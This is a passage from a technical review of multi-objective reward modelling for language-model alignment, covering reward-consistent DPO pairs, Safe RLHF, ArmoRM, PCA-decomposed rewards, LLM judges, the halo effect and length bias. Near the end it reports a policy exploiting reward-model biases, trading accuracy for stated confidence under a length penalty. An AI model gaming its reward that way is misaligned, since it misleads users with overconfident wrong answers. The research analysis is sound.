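multiplied by a positive number that depends on how strongly the policy already favours y⁺. If a second dimension prefers the other response, y⁺ and y⁻ change places and v changes sign. On any one pair, then, two dimensions' gradients point either in exactly the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for two extensions of DPO that add a second reward to the loss: the extra gradient from the second objective never opposes the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. The result concerns one pair at a time. A step on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses to other prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy as a whole will improve on both objectives.

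Inconsistent pairs seem to be common, though it is not clear how common. The 2025 version reports that in 40 per cent of HelpSteer2's pairs the preferred response was no better on harmlessness. The 2026 version reports that 60 per cent fail the test for helpfulness and harmlessness, but that figure may also include pairs where the helpfulness model disagreed with the original label. HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness ratings, so the harmlessness scores come from a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and some of the disagreements may be that model's errors.

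To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 for harmlessness, then for helpfulness on different selections of UltraFeedback pairs. The harmless rate in the table below is the percentage of responses to a set of harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on a separate set of general questions.

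| Helpfulness data | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All the original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| New consistent pairs | 84.42 | 71.13 |

The consistent pairs kept the policy harmless but taught it much less about being helpful. Xu and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few of them, and the last row shows their solution. For each prompt, they sampled eight new responses and added the original two, which gives 45 possible pairs. They used reward models to score all ten responses on both dimensions, then kept the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all the helpfulness of the original data and most of the harmlessness, though the harmless rate still fell by six points.

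They also trained for both qualities at once, on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and 10,000 from UltraFeedback, choosing the consistent pair with the largest gap in average score. This raised the mean of the two test results by 23.07 points over the original pairs, but the agreement test accounts for only part of the gain. In a control, the researchers chose pairs by the same average score without requiring agreement.

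| Data for joint training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| New pairs, agreement not required | 94.03 | 70.06 |
| New pairs, agreement required | 96.34 | 77.01 |

Nearly all the improvement in harmlessness came from sampling and scoring new responses. Requiring agreement mainly improved helpfulness, by about seven points.

The method depends on reward models scoring prompts from other datasets, and Xu and colleagues partly tested whether this works. When they built pairs for HelpSteer2 prompts, a helpfulness model trained on UltraFeedback led to a harmless rate of 85.00 and a win rate of 63.10, compared with 84.15 and 62.85 for one trained on HelpSteer2 itself. This suggests that helpfulness models can transfer, but both datasets consist largely of ordinary questions. Moving a harmlessness model from dangerous questions to ordinary ones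 is harder. The harmless rate can't reveal whether that fails, because it covers only harmful requests, where refusing is a safe choice. Needless refusals would appear, if at all, as a lower helpful win rate.

With this method, the policy learns nothing about trade-offs. Xu and colleagues describe three responses to a question about whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings. A detailed answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, a vaguer one scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. Only the first two form a consistent pair, because the detailed answer scores higher on both dimensions. The policy therefore learns that the detailed answer is better than the vague one, which is uncontroversial, but not whether it is better than the bare "no".

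Some trade-offs in the data may be worth keeping. When Xu and colleagues made 10 per cent of the data mildly inconsistent in the UltraFeedback experiment, the helpful win rate rose from 71.13 to 73.04 and the harmless rate fell from 84.42 to 82.11. At 20 per cent, the helpful rate rose only to 74.28, while the harmless rate fell much further, to 75.00. Consistent pairs become rarer as dimensions are added. If the dimensions were independent and never tied, a random pair would be consistent on two dimensions half the time, on three a quarter of the time and on four an eighth of the time. Sampling more responses makes up for this but takes more computing time. For two dimensions and 10,000 prompts, sampling took 15 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for training.

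Keeping only pairs in which one response wins on every dimension avoids conflict, but it also removes the information that made splitting the reward worthwhile. Each of these pairs has the same label on every dimension, so separate DPO losses on them are identical, and so are their gradients. Two sub-reward models trained only on these pairs would learn from the same labels, and nothing in the data would make them differ.

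### Changing the prompts

Selecting better pairs can only help if the policy sometimes produces a response that is good on both dimensions. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that for many prompts it doesn't. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each of a set of dangerous prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and had a language model rate their helpfulness from 1 to 5. More than 30 per cent of the responses got the lowest score, and sampling more did not raise the highest scores. Training for both qualities together on the larger samples didn't help much either. The helpful win rate was 54.41 with 16 responses per prompt and 54.33 with 64, while the harmless rate stayed above 99.

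They concluded that the prompt itself limits the scores. The hunting question illustrated this kind of conflict. But the limit also depends on what the raters mean by helpfulness. If they gave credit for a refusal that explained the danger and suggested an alternative, fewer responses would score 1.

The MORA method starts with prompts on which the policy's average helpfulness is low and rewrites them. A language model combines each prompt with a question of a different kind to produce several new versions. For example, a request for ways to break into a house might become a question from a burglary victim about which locks are weak. The policy then answers each version several times, and MORA discards versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining version, it measures the gap in helpfulness between the most helpful safe response and the least helpful unsafe one.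 The version with the largest gap goes into the training data, with those two responses as the pair.

Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. In joint training, the policy reached a harmless rate of 96.54 and a helpful win rate of 79.13. They report an average of 86.67 and claim a lead of 4.63 points over the strongest alternative, but the mean of their two scores is 87.84. Their comparison also omits the consistency filter, even though the scores they list for other methods are identical to those in Xu and colleagues' table. The filter scored 96.34 and 77.01, so the gain over it is 0.2 points in harmlessness and 2.1 in helpfulness.

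In a separate experiment, they kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 rewritten ones. The helpful win rate rose steadily to about 73 per cent, and the harmless rate stayed above 97 per cent once the rewritten examples were added. This is better evidence that the rewritten prompts contribute something, although the total amount of training data also grew.

MORA replaces the original question with a rewritten prompt that is easier to satisfy. When a user asks directly how to break into a house, the policy must still choose between a full answer and a refusal. The training pairs also have the same limitation as Xu and colleagues' pairs, because the preferred response is the safer one and, whenever the gap is positive, the more helpful one too. The results don't show that the limit on dangerous prompts has moved, either. Like Xu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues measured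 harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on general questions, so a policy could get full marks on both by refusing every harmful request and answering every general question.

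## Building the sub-reward models, with ratings or without

Developers with separate labels for every dimension can train one network per dimension or a single network with several outputs. Those with only overall preferences need another method.

### Separate networks for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained two networks on the same pairs of responses. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

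The helpfulness model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other network, the cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If yₕ is the more harmful response in a pair and yₗ the less harmful one, its loss is

−log σ(C(x, yₕ) − C(x, yₗ)) − log σ(sₕ · C(x, yₕ)) − log σ(sₗ · C(x, yₗ)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for harm. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

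Suppose the crowdworkers labelled both responses safe, and the model gives them costs of 1 and −1. The ranking term is 0.13, and the two safety terms are 1.31 and 0.31, for a total of 1.75. If both costs fall by 2, to −1 and −3, the ranking term stays the same but the total drops to 0.49. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two costs.

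Dai and colleagues therefore interpret zero in the cost model as the cost of an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. This zero point fixes the constant that comparisons alone leave unknown for each prompt. Safe RLHF needs that constant fixed because its training limits the average cost.

The safety labels only partly solve the roast chicken problem. They would push the costs of the answer and the refusal below zero, but if the crowdworkers had to rank the two for harm, the ranking term would still make one cost higher than the other. That difference would matter in a weighted sum, though not to a developer who only checks whether a cost is above zero.

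Over three rounds of data collection, the helpfulness model agreed with the crowdworkers' rankings on 76 to 78 per cent of test pairs, and the cost model on 74 to 76 per cent. The cost model correctly classified 96 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the next two, after the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

These figures look modest, but the agreement rate among the crowdworkers themselves was only 69.0 per cent for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7 per cent. People seem to find it easier to judge two qualities separately than to decide how to trade them off, which is a reason to split the labels even if the developer later adds the scores together.

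Using the rankings alongside the safety labels also helped. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

With separate networks, each extra dimension needs another network, which takes up memory and must be run on every response. Two networks are manageable, but nineteen would need a great deal of memory and compute.

### One network with nineteen outputs

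Most of a reward model's computation goes into processing the prompt and the response, so it takes less compute to do this once and attach several outputs. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which is built this way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that was already an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They removed its output layer and froze the rest, called the backbone. For each response, the backbone produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs is a weighted sum of them.

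The researchers fitted the outputs by regression, which minimises the average squared difference between each output and the rating it should predict. Regression avoids two of the problems with preference pairs because it uses the size of the gaps between ratings and can learn from ties.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues took the ratings from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. No example had all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. They also kept similar scales separate if they came from different raters. For example, ArmoRM has one output for helpfulness as rated by the human annotators of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and another for helpfulness as rated by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

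Since the backbone doesn't change, the outputs share no trainable parameters. Fitting them together gives the same result as fitting 19 separate linear regressions, with about 78,000 weights in total, and the researchers could do it on an ordinary CPU. But ratings on one dimension can't improve the output for another. The safety output was trained only on the 30,000 examples in BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and the code style output only on programming examples. Both also score unrelated text, such as a limerick, but nothing in their training ensures that those scores are meaningful.

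ArmoRM combines its 19 outputs into a single score using weights from a second, smaller network, called the gating network. This network takes as input the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. It can therefore give safety a large weight on a dangerous question and a small one on a mathematics problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, keeping everything else fixed. A multi-gradient method would not need the gating network, since it uses the 19 scores before they are combined.

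Most of the outputs turned out to rise with the length of the response. The gating network can't subtract length, because its weights are never negative, so the researchers corrected each output beforehand:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity output across UltraFeedback. For example, if λ is 0.6 for helpfulness, a long answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity drops to 0.42, while a short one that scores 0.7 and 0.3 drops to 0.52 and ranks higher. This is the right order if the long answer scored well because of padding, but the correction would wrongly produce the same order if the question needed the detail. The correction may also fail once the policy's responses no longer resemble those in UltraFeedback.

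In June 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The largest gains over the Bradley–Terry model were in reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8). It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from splitting the score, because ArmoRM also learned from the additional ratings and pairs. A fairer comparison would have trained a single-output model on the same data.

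### Training on preferences and ratings together

Ratings on several dimensions are much scarcer than overall preferences. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on both at once. The network has one output for overall preference and several for ratings, and its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs plus the squared error on the ratings. The backbone is also trained, unlike ArmoRM's, so the preference pairs can improve the features that the rating outputs use. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts.

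The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50. The large datasets are 400,000 preference pairs and UltraFeedback, and the small ones are 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2. "Alone" means the researchers trained a network on only the pairs or only the ratings.

| Network and data | Preference output, alone | Preference output, joint | Rating outputs, alone | Rating outputs, joint |
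|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, large | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, small | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, large | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, small | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped in every row, and helped the rating outputs most. But the researchers scored each response by the plain average of its rating outputs. For HelpSteer2, that average includes complexity and verbosity, where a higher rating isn't always better. This may be one reason the networks trained on ratings alone did so badly.

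Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If ratings and preferences are positively correlated, then under some further conditions there are constants c and ε such that

average rating score ≥ c · (preference score) − ε.

They correctly conclude that a response with a higher preference score has a higher guaranteed minimum for its average rating score, but the average itself may still be lower. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, preference scores of 4 and 2 guarantee averages of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1.2 and 1.8, respectively. The result also covers only the average, so a response could have a higher average and still do worse on one dimension.

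Splitting a reward requires each output to measure its own dimension well, and neither the theorem nor RewardBench can show whether the outputs got better at this. Better features should help, but features shaped by overall preference could also make the rating outputs more similar to one another.

There is better evidence that joint training makes a reward model harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, and checked the results with a larger reward model. When the policy trained against the joint model, the larger model's scores kept rising throughout. The researchers also trained a preference model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores. The average worked fairly well with PPO, but it did worse than the preference model alone when used to pick the best of up to 405 responses.

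The three designs differ most in how much they have to train and how often they have to read a response.

| Design | Labels | What training changes | Networks that read each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Two rankings and a safety label | Two whole networks | One per dimension |
| ArmoRM | About 585,000 rated examples, a million pairs | 19 linear outputs and a gating network | One |
| Joint training | 20,000 rated examples, 40,000 to 80,000 pairs | One whole network | One |

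The joint-training figures in the table are for two larger models, to which Zhang and colleagues added a gating network like ArmoRM's. The better of the two averaged 90.4 on the four main categories of RewardBench, matching the figure they give for ArmoRM. Its base model was a newer version of Llama than ArmoRM's, so the joint loss may not be the only reason it needed so much less data.

### Where reward-model benchmarks stand

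ArmoRM had lost its lead on the RewardBench leaderboard and ranked 24th by September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Researchers still use RewardBench, usually alongside harder tests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) pairs it with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors and avoids favoring responses for their polished style. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 new cases, most of which have one good response and three worse ones, so guessing succeeds only a quarter of the time.

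*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares reward models on six scores from five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. ArmoRM averages 62.3. FsfairX, the single-output model with the same backbone, averages 64.3 and beats ArmoRM on four of the six scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which also gives each response a single score, has the highest average, 76.9.

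This reverses the result from 2024, when ArmoRM was well ahead of the model it was developed from. The ratings may not be the cause. Wang, He and colleagues used the same backbone and ArmoRM's ratings to train a different kind of output, which generates many possible reward vectors for a response and averages them. It reached 66.2, and a version with only one dimension, trained on preference pairs, reached 65.8. The two versions had different training data, but their similar scores give little evidence that scoring 19 dimensions makes a reward model much better at choosing the best response.

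They also trained policies from the same starting model with different rewards. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the starting model scored 59.4, the policy trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5, and the one trained with FsfairX scored 73.6.

Almost all of these tests measure whether a reward model can pick the best response overall, so a model with 19 outputs has to combine them into one number. RMB, one of the five benchmarks, tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but Wang, He and colleagues average all of their model's dimensions for both. These results therefore don't show whether a harmlessness output measures harmlessness. Testing that requires separate labels for each dimension, like the ones Dai and colleagues used to test their two models.

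### Finding dimensions without ratings

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only overall preferences. It assumes that the parts of the reward correspond to the main ways a language model's internal representations of responses differ, and it calls the results Decomposed Reward Models.

They begin with a network that turns a prompt and a response into a vector of features φ(x, y), like ArmoRM's backbone. For each preference pair they compute

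z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻),

the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. They did this for 550,000 pairs from a mixture of datasets that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

Next, Luo and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components, and there are up to 2,048 of them because Gemma-2B has 2,048 features. Each component w defines a sub-reward, w · φ(x, y), which they call a head. PCA doesn't determine a component's sign, so one that tracks humour could either reward or penalise it. They therefore use each component with both signs. Most of their tests use 50 components, which makes 100 heads.

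The last step adapts the heads to a particular user or quality with a few labelled pairs, usually 5 or 15. If Lᵢ is the Bradley–Terry loss of head i on these pairs, its weight is

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

With three heads whose losses are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, the weights are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The final reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. The method needs no training apart from the PCA. By construction, the heads' score differences are uncorrelated across the 550,000 pairs (except between a component and its own negative), which is useful if you want sub-rewards that don't all rise and fall together.

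### How well the components work

Luo and colleagues tested the heads on pairs that illustrate particular qualities. With features from a Gemma-2B reward model, an ordinary head they trained on the same 550,000 pairs chose the funnier response with an accuracy of 0.690, while the best of the 100 heads reached 0.964. Accuracy improved from 0.506 to 0.798 for user-friendliness but stayed at 0.881 for scientific rigour.

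However, they picked the best head for each quality using the same pairs they used to measure its accuracy, and each quality had only a little over 80 pairs. If 100 heads guessed at random on that many pairs, the best would score about 0.64. Luck alone can't explain 0.964, but we should expect a head chosen in advance to score lower.

The test with fitted weights is fairer, because the weights depend on only five labelled pairs for each quality. As a control, Luo and colleagues replaced the components with 100 random directions and fitted the weights in the same way. They drew the random directions from two distributions. The table shows average accuracy over five qualities, including humour.

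| Heads | Gemma-2B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, no fitting | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| Random directions, uniform | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| Principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 |

Accuracy on humour was high in this test, at 0.975 on Gemma-2B. But uniform random directions reached 0.907, so most of the gain over the trained head didn't depend on PCA. The trained head is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the five examples and so can't adjust to a user who wants humour. Random directions are a more informative baseline, and the PCA components were more accurate than them on average for both networks.

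They also did better when Luo and colleagues took the features from Gemma-2-9b-it, an ordinary chat model. The paper reports gains of 7.8 and 26 per cent over the trained head on two benchmarks, but in its table these are the gains over random directions. The gains over the trained head are about 9 and 7 per cent, so the paper overstates the second.

### Testing the argument for principal components

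Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that principal components capture preferences. They consider a head w that maximises

E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²,

where λ is positive and penalises large weights, and they assume that z averages zero. The gradient is E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw. For small t, they replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct, where c is a constant they don't specify. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

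Σw = (2λ/c) w, where Σ = E[zzᵀ].

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, so the best head appears to be one of them. Luo and colleagues say the connection is only approximate.

The sign of c is wrong. As t increases, 1 − σ(t) decreases, and the correct approximation is ½ − t/4. With c = −¼, the equation becomes Σw = −8λw, which requires a negative eigenvalue. Σ has none, because wᵀΣw is the average of (w · z)², which can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every response the same score.

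This conclusion does not require any approximation. At w = 0 the gradient is half the average of z, which is zero by assumption. The function being maximised is strictly concave, so w = 0 is its only maximum.

The argument still fails if the length of w is fixed at 1 instead of penalised. For small scores t = w · z, log σ(t) is about −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. When z has mean zero, the t/2 term averages to zero, so the best w minimises the average of (w · z)². This w is the component with the least variation, which PCA puts last.

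The problem comes from assuming that z averages zero. The average of z, μ, is the typical difference between a preferred response and a rejected one, which is the main thing a reward model needs to learn. Luo and colleagues used scikit-learn's *PCA* with its default settings, which subtract the average first.

Subtracting the average difference before PCA can put the most accurate head last. Suppose there are two features, and four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (−3, 1), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The preferred response is always one point higher on the second feature, and the first feature is unrelated to the choice, so the head (0, 1) ranks all four pairs correctly. The average difference is also (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). PCA then puts (1, 0) first, although it ranks only half the pairs correctly, and puts (0, 1) last because no variation remains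 in that direction.

If μ stays in, the same approximation gives a sensible answer:

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. This starts from the average difference and gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation. In the example it points along (0, 1), as it should.

Even without centring, the PCA components would not depend on which response in each pair the labeller preferred. If the labeller had preferred the other response, z would become −z, but zzᵀ, and therefore Σ, would be the same. Centring replaces Σ with Σ − μμᵀ, so the labels affect the components only through μ, the average that centring subtracts. The components describe how responses differ from one another, which may have little to do with what people prefer.

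The first PCA component did as well as the trained head, with an overall accuracy of 0.735 against 0.733 on RewardBench with Gemma-2B, probably because the features came from a network that was already a reward model. That earlier training would have supplied the information about preferences by spreading responses out according to how good they were. PCA can find that direction because the gap between the two responses varies so much in size from pair to pair.

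The rest comes from the user's examples. When scores are small, the weight on a component minus the weight on its negative is roughly proportional to the average of w · z over those examples. The method then scores two new responses by checking whether they differ in the same way as the user's pairs did on average, along only 50 directions. Random directions allow a rougher version of the same comparison, which would explain why they often work too.

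If a developer has five or fifteen labelled pairs for a quality, the directions of greatest variation are a good place to look for it, and better on average than random directions. This could be a way to build a sub-reward model with little labelling for a dimension that has no ratings, though the developer still has to choose the dimension and label the pairs. The fitted rewards can overlap even though the directions don't. The weights for storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humour. Luo and colleagues didn't check what each head measured, and they only tested the heads on choosing between finished responses, so it isn't known how well the heads would work in training.

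### Judges that score one criterion at a time

A language-model judge can also grade responses against written criteria, as in QA-LIGN and the study by Gaebler and colleagues. To keep the dimensions separate, the judge can receive the prompt, the response and one criterion at a time. Its grade then becomes the sub-reward for that criterion.

Judges suit the shared-domain condition well because a criterion can include instructions for prompts where it hardly applies. For example, the description of harmlessness might state that refusing to give a roasting time earns no extra credit. Adding that sentence is enough if the judge follows it, while a network trained on dangerous prompts would need new data to learn the same thing.

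The main drawback is the compute a judge needs. With ten criteria and eight responses to each prompt, the judge produces 80 grades, while a network like ArmoRM reads each of the eight responses once. Wang, He and colleagues point out that judges that reason at length before answering need especially large amounts of compute. Coarse grades are another problem, because the policy learns nothing about honesty from eight responses that all get 4 out of 5 for it. Grading the criteria separately doesn't make the grades independent, because the same model produces all of them and may favour a confident tone whatever the criterion.

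Accuracy is harder to assess. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o averages 67.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68.5, both better than ArmoRM but well below the best trained reward model. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to compare judges that work from a rubric, or written list of criteria, and separates errors caused by a bad rubric from other errors. Its judges, too, pick the best of four responses, so the accuracy of grades on individual criteria remains untested.

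Developers can avoid most of the cost by using the judge only once, to grade a fixed set of responses, and then training a cheaper network to predict the grades. ArmoRM already does this for about 240,000 of its 585,000 rated examples, which come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the grading. The network is fast enough to use throughout training, but it will reproduce many of the judge's mistakes and be less reliable on responses unlike the ones it learned from.

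## Why the dimensions stay entangled

Sub-rewards trained on separate labels can still be correlated. The qualities may go together in the responses, since a factually wrong answer is rarely helpful. Raters may let an overall impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A reward model may also base several scores on the same feature of a response, such as its length. Better labelling can reduce the halo effect, and better training can reduce the reliance on length. A real relationship between two qualities should stay in the scores, even though it makes a multi-gradient method less useful.

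### How closely the ratings move together

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how each of the dataset's other four ratings correlates with helpfulness, and *HelpSteer* (2023) reports the same correlations for the earlier dataset. The last two columns below are for HelpSteer2. Agreement is a weighted kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

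| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Variance along one axis | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.55 |

The variance column follows from the correlation. If two ratings are each rescaled to variance 1 and have correlation ρ, their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ and their difference has variance 2 − 2ρ, so the axis along which both rise together accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the total. That share is 50 per cent for uncorrelated ratings and 95 per cent at a correlation of 0.9, which leaves only 5 per cent for cases where one quality improves relative to the other. If the scores are normally distributed, the two ratings put a random pair of responses in opposite orders arccos(ρ)/π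 of the time, which is about 14 per cent at ρ = 0.9 and 11 per cent for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness tracks helpfulness so closely because nearly all the responses were coherent (averaging 3.64 out of 4), so factual accuracy accounted for most of the remaining differences in helpfulness. These correlations therefore depend on the responses in the dataset as well as on the qualities being rated. If a policy rarely made factual errors, its correctness scores would vary little and might stop tracking helpfulness.

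Definitions can overlap too. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a helpful assistant as one that gives "accurate, relevant, and up-to-date information", and a truthful one as faithful to the facts. Ratings based on these descriptions would be correlated even if the rater made no mistakes.

The agreement figures suggest that raters' errors are also linked. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so if two raters agree at 0.79, the averages of two separate panels of three should correlate at about (3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. If different people rated helpfulness and correctness, the two scores should correlate at no more than roughly that level, even if they measured the same quality. The actual correlation is 0.94. The margin is small and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that a rater's error on one scale often carries over to the other. This can happen without a halo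 effect, because a rater who wrongly believes that a claim is false will reasonably mark the response down on both scales.

### Measuring the halo effect

Good responses tend to be good in several ways, so a high correlation between ratings isn't enough to show halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines halo as the correlation that remains after accounting for real quality. In the study, 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. A statistical model predicted each grade from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill. Halo was the average correlation between the prediction errors on different skills.

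Sunkavalli's planned comparison of these judges with trained human raters grading English essays suggested that the models had at least as much halo as the humans. But when both used the same scoring scheme, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters, so it remains unclear which group has more.

In Sunkavalli's test, asking for each grade in a separate call cut the judges' halo effect by half, though separate calls cost more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges take one criterion at a time, and cites research on halo in human ratings going back to 1920. A developer could go further and give each dimension to a different judge, which would stop one judge's general impression from affecting every score.

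### Length as a shared feature

Length is the best-studied feature that several sub-rewards can share, partly because it is easy to measure. In HelpSteer2's human ratings, the correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters is only 0.08. Reward models often depend on length more than these ratings do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of 0.27 to 0.47 in four cases, and a correction lowered none of them.

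Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model with a separate output for verbosity can learn to distinguish verbosity from quality. That output may help, but it isn't enough. ArmoRM has one, and most of its other outputs still rose with verbosity until its developers subtracted the verbosity output from them.

*ODIN* (2024) separates the two during training. Its reward model has a quality output r_Q and a length output r_L on the same backbone. Their sum goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, so together they must explain which response people preferred. A second term,

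|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's towards one. A third term, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the two outputs' weight vectors towards a right angle. Policy training then uses only the quality output.

The third term would not be enough on its own. Suppose one output depends only on the first of two features and the other only on the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but if the features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the outputs.

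ODIN's rank correlation with length (Kendall's tau) was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model agreed with people.

| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 | 70.1 |
| ODIN | 82.4 | 45.4 | 69.2 |

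ODIN still chose the longer response more often than people did, even though its correlation with length is near zero. People preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of the pairs. Based on the accuracies in the table, ODIN chose it about 73 per cent of the time and the ordinary model about 78 per cent.

Both results can be true because the correlation is computed across responses to many different prompts, while the accuracies come from comparing two responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 2 and 3, and responses of 300 and 400 words to another score 1.5 and 2.5. The longer response scores one point higher on each prompt, yet the correlation between length and score across all four responses is zero. ODIN's length term can miss the same effect because it uses correlations across a batch of preferred responses and across a batch of rejected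 ones, never within a pair.

ODIN still improved the policies. At similar response lengths, eight students and GPT-4 preferred policies trained on its quality output to those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

Researchers have since tried other ways to remove the effect of length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between reward and length instead of assuming a straight line, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty during reward-model training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published correction on five reward models and found the same gap between results across prompts and within them. On one set of questions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among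 responses to the same prompt, the four newest models then favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before.

Removing the incentive for length can also shift optimization pressure to a related feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. At the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. This is probably because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

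A review of 30 published corrections for reward-model biases, including ODIN, found that none had been tested for its effect on the trained policy's confidence. A developer who subtracts the effect of length from every sub-reward could therefore leave them all depending on confidence instead.

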